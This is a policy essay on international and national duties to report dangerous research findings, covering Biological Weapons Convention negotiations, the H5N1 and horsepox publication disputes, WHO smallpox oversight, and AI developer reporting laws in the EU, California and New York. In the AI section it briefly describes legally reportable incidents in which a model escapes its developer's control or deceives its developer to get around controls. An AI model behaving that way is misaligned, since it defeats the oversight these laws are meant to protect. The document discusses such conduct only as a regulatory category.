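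Lawmakers could penalise clearer failures, such as refusing to complete a required assessment, failing to report a result that plainly matches a list, or hiding a finding that the scientist's own messages show she thought dangerous. The US policy of July 2026 goes further by also penalising a failure to recognise a reportable result. The virologist could easily see that her result matches the policy's list, but Greene and colleagues' experts differed on questions like whether her virus could also do serious harm to society. Agencies could reduce the unfairness by protecting anyone who promptly asks an adviser and follows the advice.

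A duty that only required a scientist to talk to an adviser could work with much less agreement about the definitions. Spending an hour discussing each of the 1,008 flagged papers would take about 126 working days, a sixteenth of the time needed for the full reviews. If the scientist and adviser disagreed, they could each write down what harm they expected and how it might happen, as Greene and colleagues recommend for review forms. They would then know whether they needed more facts or differed about how much risk to accept. However, a scientist who never thinks of misuse won't start the conversation, so the duty would have to require everyone in the relevant fields to answer a few questions when they get their results.

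## Whether states would accept and obey a duty to report

A country that makes its scientists answer questions about their results may still not share the answers with other countries. An international body could appraise the virologist's finding only if her government accepted a duty to report it and obeyed that duty even when it would rather keep the finding secret. The Biological Weapons Convention provides evidence on both points. Its members have spent almost four years negotiating over much milder duties, and they have exchanged yearly returns since the late 1980s.

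### Four years of talks in Geneva

The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the members did not agree to take up verification again until December 2022. That month they set up a working group, open to all of them, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. The group had 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

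The proposal closest to international appraisal is the science advisory mechanism in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), written by the chair. Each member could nominate one expert to a group that would review assigned topics. A committee of up to 25 experts, serving as individuals, would then report its findings and recommendations to the members. The experts could warn about scientific developments that pose a significant risk of misuse, but they could not make decisions, and no state would have to send them anything. They would probably hear of the virologist's result only if her field was already on their agenda and somebody volunteered it.

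The draft's transparency measures were equally cautious. Officials who prepare the yearly returns under the confidence-building measures (CBMs) would be offered training, and struggling states could temporarily send partial returns. Members would review the forms every five years and could voluntarily take extra transparency measures. Mandatory declarations appeared only as a topic for another working group, which would report to a conference expected in 2032. Even those declarations would be meant for checking compliance, so they might not cover discoveries.

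Several countries held up agreement, for different reasons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. The December 2025 session he describes was meant to adopt the final report but ended with only about half the text agreed. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed letting non-member donors such as the European Union pay for cooperation projects.

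The most important dispute for a duty to report is whether new bodies should decide by consensus. Some members want every new body to do so, while others object that this would give each state a veto. At the last meeting in August 2026, Germany wanted to put square brackets around the words "by consensus" in a paragraph on the science mechanism, to mark them as not agreed. Russia then asked to return to the chair's earlier wording, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

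Such a veto closed the 2025 annual meeting of the convention's members on its first day. In December, 119 delegations came to Geneva for what was planned as a three-day meeting. Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part, as it had in the two previous years. The World Health Organization and the European Union were among those that had applied to observe. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on rules of procedure or a programme of work, so they set the dates for 2026 and ended the meeting. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

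Under the chair's draft, the same annual meeting would manage the science mechanism and assign it topics. If one state can stop the meeting from discussing anything of substance, it can also keep the experts from appraising a new danger.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text by the time the working group's ninth session closed on 21 August 2026. They settled the section on CBMs that afternoon, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. But none of the text counts unless members adopt the whole report, and they have only one more session, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if they fail.

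In CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie judges that the vast majority of the delegations he spoke to support the overall package and that only a few are holding it up. These talks therefore don't show that most governments would refuse a duty to report. They do suggest that if every member must consent, the most reluctant ones will decide how much anyone has to report. Willing states could make a separate treaty, but it would probably leave out the countries whose secret research worries them most.

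Governments have accepted stricter duties elsewhere, usually after a public failure. They negotiated the IAEA's Additional Protocol after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, and they rewrote the International Health Regulations after SARS. A dangerous finding that nobody has misused puts much less pressure on them.

### How many states send their returns

The CBMs show how states treat a duty they have accepted, at least politically. No more than half of the parties sent a return in any year before 2021. States sent 104 returns in 2023, the first total above 100, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, but nearly half of the parties still did not take part regularly. Many of the recent gains have come from states submitting for the first time.

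For that study, researchers asked people who work on the convention why participation is so low. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they interviewed 53 people from 24 countries, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices, and 11 governments declined, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the returns seriously.

Even these people disagreed about whether states have to take part. Some argued that members had agreed to the measures by consensus and were bound by that decision, as they are by decisions about their yearly financial contributions. Others considered the returns voluntary because the treaty doesn't mention them.

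The other main obstacle was the amount of work. Officials have to find out which ministries, companies and laboratories hold the information, and some don't know which programmes they have to report. The first return takes the most effort, and in later years many officials just update the previous one. They couldn't do this under a duty to report discoveries, because a new finding has no earlier entry to update.

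Several delegations said preparing a return had taught them about their country's laboratories and exposed gaps in its laws. People from poorer countries also valued the returns as a way to find partners and assistance. A duty to report might therefore attract more states if it came with help, such as advice on making a laboratory safer.

The interviewees also said that states put little effort into their returns because they doubt the value of the returns in general, many of which are missing or incomplete and hardly any of which are analysed. This lack of effort in turn makes the returns less useful. The convention's support unit has had no formal role in summarising them, and it is unclear how much governments use the information themselves. A state that leaves something out therefore probably runs little risk that anyone will notice.

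The number of returns also overstates how much states disclose. The cover page lets a government tick "nothing to declare" for each form, and a return made up entirely of such ticks counts the same as a full one. Allowing partial returns, as the chair's draft proposed, would raise the total further without making the information complete. The problem would be worse for discoveries, because "nothing to declare" would be true for most countries in most years, and readers could not tell when it was false.

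### Withheld reports in South Korea and Tanzania

South Korea's experience shows that a legally binding duty can expose hidden research. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004 and required it to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle for the first time. That August the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but had enriched some of it to 77 per cent, not far below the level usual in weapons. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. The IAEA then established that the institute had produced about 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it.

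All this work used nuclear material, so South Korea should have reported it under its older safeguards agreement. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge and that it had learned of the laser experiments while preparing its first declaration. Besides the new duty, the government faced pressure from inspectors, who had found traces of plutonium in samples from the old reactor site in the late 1990s and had asked about the laser research before 2004. The protocol also gave them wider access, so the government had reason to think they would find out anyway.

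In November 2004 the IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments a matter of serious concern. The board also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The agency kept investigating, and in 2008 it concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

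The case is good evidence that a duty to declare research makes governments question their own scientists. It is weaker evidence that they would report discoveries promptly, since the plutonium experiment had stayed hidden for 22 years and the laser work for four. Inspectors can also collect uranium and plutonium particles years after an experiment, whereas the virologist's knowledge leaves no such trace.

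Under the health regulations, WHO can learn of a danger even when a government says little. On 10 September 2019 it received unofficial reports that a patient in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania told WHO that it had no Ebola cases, but did not share its clinical data or test results and would not send samples abroad for confirmation. On 21 September WHO reported publicly that the government had withheld this information. Nobody established that the patient had Ebola, so Tanzania may have been right. But other countries could not judge the risk without the data, and the regulations required Tanzania to share them.

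WHO could act because the regulations allow it to use unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. Doctors, relatives and travellers see signs of an outbreak, so the government is rarely the only source. But the virologist may be the only person who knows about her discovery when she makes it. WHO also could not penalise Tanzania except through publicity.

### Signs of an unreported discovery

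A secret weapons factory needs a building, power, supplies and workers, and it may release traces of what it makes, so inspectors who suspect one know roughly what to look for. An undeclared discovery may require only what a laboratory already uses for lawful work. Even if inspectors found the result in a notebook, the government could reply that nobody had understood its importance. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to show what officials knew as well as what the laboratory did.

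Outsiders can still look for indirect signs of secret research, such as scientists ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. But fission was a famous field, and many of its leading scientists had stopped publishing at once. A single virologist who stops publishing is more likely to have lost her grant or changed jobs than to have begun secret work.

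Patents can give a similar hint if a company that usually files them stops doing so in one area. But they are a poor guide to the most sensitive findings, because governments can keep the patent applications secret and academic scientists often don't file any.

Purchases can reveal a weapons programme once it moves into production. In the 1990s UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for the nutrients, and in July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme. But the virologist could make her discovery with ordinary supplies, and her government would have no unusual order to hide until it decided to make a weapon.

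The best sources are people who know the secret, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who told Britain about the Soviet programme. But he defected after years inside it, and outsiders can't count on a defector. At the December 2025 meeting, the United States hosted a discussion of its president's proposal to use artificial intelligence to verify compliance with the convention. Software could compare papers, patents and purchases faster than people can, but it would still need some outward trace to find.

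A simple calculation shows why weak detection matters. Suppose that a government gains *B* by hiding something, that others have a probability *p* of discovering it, and that discovery would cost the government *L*. If it cares only about this balance, it will hide the thing when

*B* > *pL*

If others had a 50 per cent chance of discovering a hidden factory but only a 2 per cent chance of discovering a hidden finding, the penalty for hiding the finding would have to be 25 times as large to deter a government equally. South Korea and Tanzania mainly suffered embarrassment and closer scrutiny, so penalties that large seem unlikely.

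### When the state decides whether it owes a report

A government may be able to avoid reporting without breaking the rule. If the duty applies only to findings that the state itself has judged dangerous, a state that never makes that judgement never has to report. Officials can avoid making it without lying, by leaving a virologist's letter unanswered, asking for more data, or deciding that her result belongs to another ministry.

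Suppose scientists in one country make 100 dangerous findings. They recognise the danger in 80 cases and tell a ministry, which formally assesses 40 of them, judges 30 to be dangerous and reports 27. The government has reported 90 per cent of the 30 findings it was obliged to report, but only 27 per cent of all the dangerous ones. If the ministry assessed only 10 findings, judged 7 to be dangerous and reported all 7, its compliance would rise to 100 per cent, but the international body would learn of 7 dangerous findings instead of 27.

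The health regulations reduce this problem by giving a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event. A treaty on findings could likewise require a ministry to answer a scientist's report within a fixed time, and treat a missed deadline as a decision that the finding is reportable. Officials could not then avoid the duty by delaying, but they could still avoid it by quickly answering that the finding is harmless or by discouraging scientists from writing to them.

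Another remedy is to start the duty when somebody authorises a project, because an approval has a date and a signature even if nobody judges the results. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for cyber weapons that can attack without a person approving each action. A government would have to notify a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours of authorising the use of such a weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had completed the required reviews, and describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The committee could question the reviewers in private, because they would find it harder to give consistent false testimony than to falsify a form.

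A country could adopt the proposal alone, without a treaty. But the proposal would inform the country's own legislators, and even that would require new laws. Of the six oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues compared, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues also know of no direct test of whether questioning reviewers would keep a government honest. Their rule exempts purely defensive tools, which would be a large loophole in biology, where governments describe secret research on pathogens as defence.

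A duty to notify an international body when research is authorised might have exposed South Korea's laser experiments in 2000, if approval by the institute counted as approval by the state. It would have missed the mousepox result, because the Australian scientists had approval for research on controlling mice. It would miss the virologist's finding for the same reason. The Soviet Union authorised its biological weapons programme in secret and would have ignored the rule.

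Governments could cover more unexpected findings by requiring a closing report on every notified project, even when nothing dangerous emerged. The recipient could then see when a report was missing, whereas it cannot see when nobody has judged whether a finding is dangerous. This would work only if the notified categories were broad enough to include projects like the virologist's, and someone would have to read many uneventful reports. Inspectors would also need to check some reports against laboratory records, because a false report would look just like a true one. The talks in Geneva give little reason to expect states to agree to such checks soon.

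Other states or individual scientists could also have the right to start an inquiry. This right would help most when a government ignores its own researchers, but governments could misuse it against rivals. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine both denied. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met to discuss the accusation but did not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it. A false accusation about a discovery would be harder to disprove than one about a laboratory.

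Treating late reports leniently might lead states to disclose findings that inspectors would never discover. South Korea faced few consequences for its disclosure, which may somewhat encourage governments in a similar position. But if leniency has no time limit, a state can use a finding in secret for years and report it once the advantage has gone. A treaty could limit this by forgiving late reports only during a short period after a state joins, or only when the state reports before anyone else has raised a question.

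## What appraisal has done with dangerous findings

Even a prompt and honest report achieves little unless the recipient can act on it usefully. No international body has had a general power to appraise discoveries, but expert committees and governments have had to deal with alarming results in biology. Their influence depended largely on how early they learned of the results and whether they controlled anything the scientists needed.

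### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu somewhat as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result. Both men had US government funding, and they sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

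The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. In December the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members called this step unprecedented for the life sciences in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. It also began planning how to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

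In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, where they read the full and the shortened papers under strict security. They concluded that leaving out the details would not work. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, and the group saw no quick way to share them with laboratories in many countries while keeping them secret. Knowledgeable scientists could also work out what was missing, because the researchers had not used new techniques. Most of the group preferred to publish both papers in full, after explaining the research to the public and reviewing laboratory safety.

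The argument about knowledgeable scientists is weaker than it looks, because if they can fill the gaps in a shortened paper, shortening it does little harm to skilled defenders and still hinders less skilled attackers. The group was also not neutral. Its members included Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told the news service that the number of scientists present would tend to turn the group against restrictions, as would WHO's wish to protect a new agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive benefits in return. The two people who opposed full publication were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute that had funded the studies.

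The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority now thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information about how the virus was evolving in nature made the results look more useful for spotting dangerous strains, and members worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the original, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it.

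The board received revised manuscripts, explanations from the authors, unpublished data and a classified briefing between its two decisions, so it is hard to tell what changed members' minds. The reversal still suggests that appraisers should question the scientists before deciding. But an author who wants to publish has a reason to make a result sound less alarming, so appraisers also need experts who can check the explanations independently.

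### The Dutch licence and the year's pause

Only the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop Fouchier's paper. Van der Bruggen (2015) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the American dispute surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as the only instrument available. They treated sending the manuscript to a foreign journal as an export of sensitive technology. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012, but his employer challenged the requirement in court.

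In 2013 a Dutch court upheld the requirement. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* explained that similar studies in the Netherlands would then also need a licence. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling on the grounds that the medical centre had received its licence and so had no case. After three years of litigation, it was still unclear whether the law had allowed the government to review a scientific paper by threatening to refuse a licence.

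*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in the spring of 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The journals had aimed for mid-March, according to CIDRAP News, so the dispute delayed publication by about three months at most. The pause in research lasted a year instead of 60 days. During the pause, the US government issued its 2012 policy on dual use research of concern, and experts advised on safety for WHO's *Guidance for adoption of appropriate risk control measures to conduct safe research* (2012).

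The delay therefore improved the rules for later experiments and gave the authors time to clarify their results. It did not produce a way to share sensitive details with the people who needed them, although the NSABB urged the government in March to build one quickly. Thirteen years later, the researchers who found the flaw in DNA screening had to make their own arrangement. The delay also could not make the main result secret again, because Fouchier had announced it before the board saw his paper.

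The NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, including the two bird flu papers, and journals published all six, according to the National Academies. In 2005 the board approved a paper on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* published it without them. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserved a thoughtful hearing but could not forbid a paper just because they considered it sensitive. The National Academies point out that the board has no legal power to restrict information. The US constitution also strongly limits what the government can do about research it has not funded. Six papers are too few to show how the board would handle a much more dangerous one.

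### Permission to study smallpox

WHO has more control over smallpox research, because its committee must approve any work with the live smallpox virus (variola), which only the two authorised laboratories in the United States and Russia may keep. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists this research among the activities the committee oversees, along with safety inspections of the two laboratories, sequencing of the stored samples and the supply of viral DNA to other researchers.

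The committee does not approve every proposal. WHO recorded that in 2014 the committee received one new proposal to use live virus and did not approve it. The committee also learns a good deal about the collections between proposals. According to part of its 2021 report, reproduced in the forum post *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*, scientists had sequenced 20 original specimens in 2020 and nobody had added new batches of virus to the working stocks.

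Viral DNA is harder to control, because laboratories elsewhere may hold pieces of it. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that the committee wanted to let laboratories worldwide work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of the virus's genome. This was only advice, and other WHO bodies had to make the final decision (WHO, 2004). WHO adopted the 20 per cent limit for every laboratory except the two that hold the virus. It has since updated its recommendations, which now also cover making the DNA artificially (WHO, *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak*, 2017).

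WHO does not inspect other laboratories for smallpox DNA, so these limits depend on national governments and on the companies that sell DNA. In 2015 WHO's advisers recommended that states give the limits legal force, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the health campaign group PHM. In a country that has not done this, a laboratory could ignore the limits without breaking any law.

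The United States and Russia have accepted WHO's inspections and reviews for many years, but the committee has seldom asked them to give up anything they valued. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO's members vote, decided in 1996 and 1999 that the remaining virus should be destroyed. According to WHO, the Assembly reaffirmed those decisions in 2011 but still had to agree on a date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for research, with another review planned for 2029. So nobody knows whether either country would obey an order to destroy its stock.

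States can also break the rules without knowing it. In July 2014 staff clearing out a US government laboratory in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus that had apparently been there since the 1950s. The United States reported the discovery to WHO. For decades no inspector had looked there, because everyone believed the only American stock was in Atlanta.

### The synthesis of horsepox

WHO's control over smallpox research would weaken if scientists could make the virus without going to either of the laboratories that hold it. In 2015 its advisers concluded that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning, WHO told its member states. Soon afterwards, a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, built horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox but is not known to be a serious danger to people. The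 team and Tonix, the company that paid for the work, hoped to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine.

Evans presented the work to the WHO committee in November 2016, after it had succeeded. He had not needed the committee's approval, because its mandate covers smallpox virus and not its relatives. The committee described the work in its meeting report but had no power to restrict the result or stop him from publishing it. Tonix announced the project in early 2017, and newspapers reported it that summer. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research had reviewed it.

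WHO thus had more than a year's notice of the paper, but the authors and a journal decided whether to publish it. Biosecurity specialists objected that the paper would help anyone trying to re-create smallpox. Koblentz also argued, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the commercial case even weaker. The researchers replied that the original smallpox vaccines may have come from horses, so a horsepox vaccine was worth testing.

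Experts could usefully have had that argument before the work began, when a doubtful benefit would have been a reason not to do it. Once the team succeeded, other scientists knew the work was possible, whether or not anyone needed the vaccine. An early review would have required a rule covering harmless relatives of smallpox as well as smallpox itself, and such a rule would also apply to a lot of ordinary vaccine research.

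### How timing and power limited the choices

| Case | When the appraisers heard | What they could still influence | What power they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, NSABB | After a conference talk and submission to journals | Details in the papers; rules for later work | Advice |
| Bird flu, Dutch government | At the same stage | Whether the paper could go to a foreign journal | A licence of doubtful legality |
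| Live smallpox virus, WHO | Before the work | Whether and how the work went ahead | Approval, backed by control of the virus |
| Horsepox, WHO | After the work, 14 months before publication | Details in the paper, by persuasion | None |

WHO's committee can turn down a smallpox project because it decides before there is a result, and because a scientist can't easily get the virus anywhere else. The 1946 plan similarly relied on control of uranium. But a body that could only refuse permission would be no use to the university virologist whose altered virus evades every vaccine, because she didn't expect that result and already has the virus.

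If she reported in the first week, though, an outside body would have more choices than the NSABB had, because she would not yet have given a talk or shown a manuscript to reviewers. The body could ask her to wait while a few vaccine makers studied the problem. California researchers did something similar in 2013, when they discovered what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They withheld its genetic details because there was no known antidote. The National Academies report that scientists later found existing antitoxins worked against it. No outside body had to order the delay, and the secrecy did little harm because it lasted only until somebody had tested the treatments.

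Advice can also work without legal power if the people concerned want to cooperate. Flu researchers extended their pause to a year, although no law required it. They had reasons besides goodwill, since the US agencies that funded much of the research had also promised to observe the pause. A company with its own money or a government laboratory working in secret would have had less reason to stop.

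### The danger of a central file

An international body that received many reports would collect the world's most dangerous findings in one place. Each finding might be reasonably safe in its own laboratory, partly because a thief would not know which of thousands of laboratories to rob. He could find out from a central file, and even a list of titles would be an information hazard.

Shared secrets have leaked before. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they helped the country build a nuclear bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco was a business, not an arms-control body, but the case shows how much harm one person with access can do.

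Member states may also misuse an international body from within. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on the UN teams that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. The inspectors depended on governments for staff and equipment, and a new body for appraising discoveries probably would too. A government that lent it a virologist could ask her about the discoveries she had reviewed there.

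The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has the most developed rules against leaks of confidential information. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention limits access to such information to staff who need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The organisation grades documents by sensitivity, and the director-general must investigate suspected breaches. If a state and the organisation disagree about a breach, a separate commission considers the dispute. But the director-general can only discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for what its staff reveal.

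These rules have not prevented every leak. In 2019, internal documents from the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. An inquiry reported in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The documents concerned what had happened in Douma, not how to make a weapon, so the leak mainly damaged trust in the organisation. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters while the organisation was examining the Salisbury poisoning. Russia denied that they were spying.

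Neither incident is known to have helped anyone make a weapon, but this is only weak evidence that the rules work, because spies try to leave no trace. The OPCW also has an easier task than a body for discoveries would. The declarations it receives mostly describe stocks, plants and quantities, and the convention entitles other members to see many of them, because sharing them builds trust. Sharing the virologist's method with every member would defeat the purpose of reporting it confidentially.

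Tiered access could reduce the danger. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The Security Council's five permanent members received the full text, and the ten elected members received a shorter version without details that could help someone build weapons. Some elected members resented this. The division made some sense for nuclear secrets, since all five permanent members already had nuclear weapons, but no group of countries is an equally obvious choice to hold a dangerous biological finding.

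A body could instead divide access among its own staff. Suppose that 20 people can read all 100 findings in a file, and that each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any year. The chance of at least one leak over ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, about 18 per cent, and a single leak could reveal all 100 findings. If only three of the 20 could read each finding, the chance that a particular finding leaked would fall to about 3 per cent. The overall chance of a leak would stay the same, but each person would have access to an average of 15 findings instead of 100.

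This doesn't protect against a hacker who can copy the whole file. The National Academies warn that storing and sending research digitally makes it more vulnerable to hacking. The body could keep a short description of what each finding does and leave the method in the laboratory, where a few appraisers could read it if necessary. But university computers may be less secure than the body's, and appraisers sometimes need more than a short description. The NSABB reversed its advice on bird flu partly because of details about how dangerous the altered viruses were, so appraisers who had seen only a summary could have made the wrong decision.

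## What AI developers must report before release

A few governments now require companies to report on AI models that might be dangerous. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data, and often discover what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. If a test shows that the model can break into well-protected computers, the result could help both defenders and attackers. The developer then has to decide what to tell the government and the public, and when.

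Developers of the most advanced models usually publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they release it. California law requires this report, and the European Union and China require other reports by the time of release. But most testing by governments depends on voluntary agreements.

### Computing power as a trigger

The EU and California both decide which models to cover by how much computing went into training them. The EU's threshold is initially 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

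To estimate the total, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the training time in seconds. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so the company would pass the EU's threshold after 29 days and California's after 289. If it plans to train for 60 days, it will have to notify the EU but will not have to report anything to California.

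The main advantage of the trigger is that the company can do this calculation before training starts, whereas the virologist could not know in advance that her virus would evade vaccines. According to a recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can tell whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it because they have to reserve computing power beforehand.

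However, a model's danger does not depend only on the computing power used to train it. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing, and a specialised model for biology may be dangerous well below either threshold. To partly correct for this, the EU lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria, and lets a developer whose model is above the threshold argue that it is harmless. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions.

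### Reports to the European Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, so it may contain little about what the model can do.

The Commission learns more from the model report that developers submit under the EU's 2025 code of practice. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI is among those that have signed it. The report describes the developer's tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.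 The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

The act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those the biological review bodies had, apart from WHO's control over smallpox research. But the Commission will often use them after release, when people may already have misused the model.

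Two exclusions in the EU AI Act limit what the Commission hears about. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the privacy association IAPP. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

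### State laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fills part of that gap. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to any developer that trains a model above the threshold, with more duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or at release, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

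The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information already publicly available elsewhere in a similar form does not count.

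Developers may remove details from the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Removing details limits the information hazard, but the state does not automatically receive what was removed.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need them may read them. Unlike the published report, the summary is due even if the developer never releases the model. If a developer discovers a danger the day after sending a summary, the next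 one may not be due for three months.

Incidents have shorter deadlines, including for models used only internally. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents cover theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to injury, loss of control that leads to injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody might not qualify.

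*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison by Gomez and others of the California and EU incident rules. The comparison found that developers have no duty to report near misses, and that the rules provide no way to combine several related incidents that are each too small to report.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Junior biologists who are worried about a supervisor's experiment often lack both this protection and an anonymous way to report it.

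New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### From a federal order to voluntary testing

In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies training models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a small one might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

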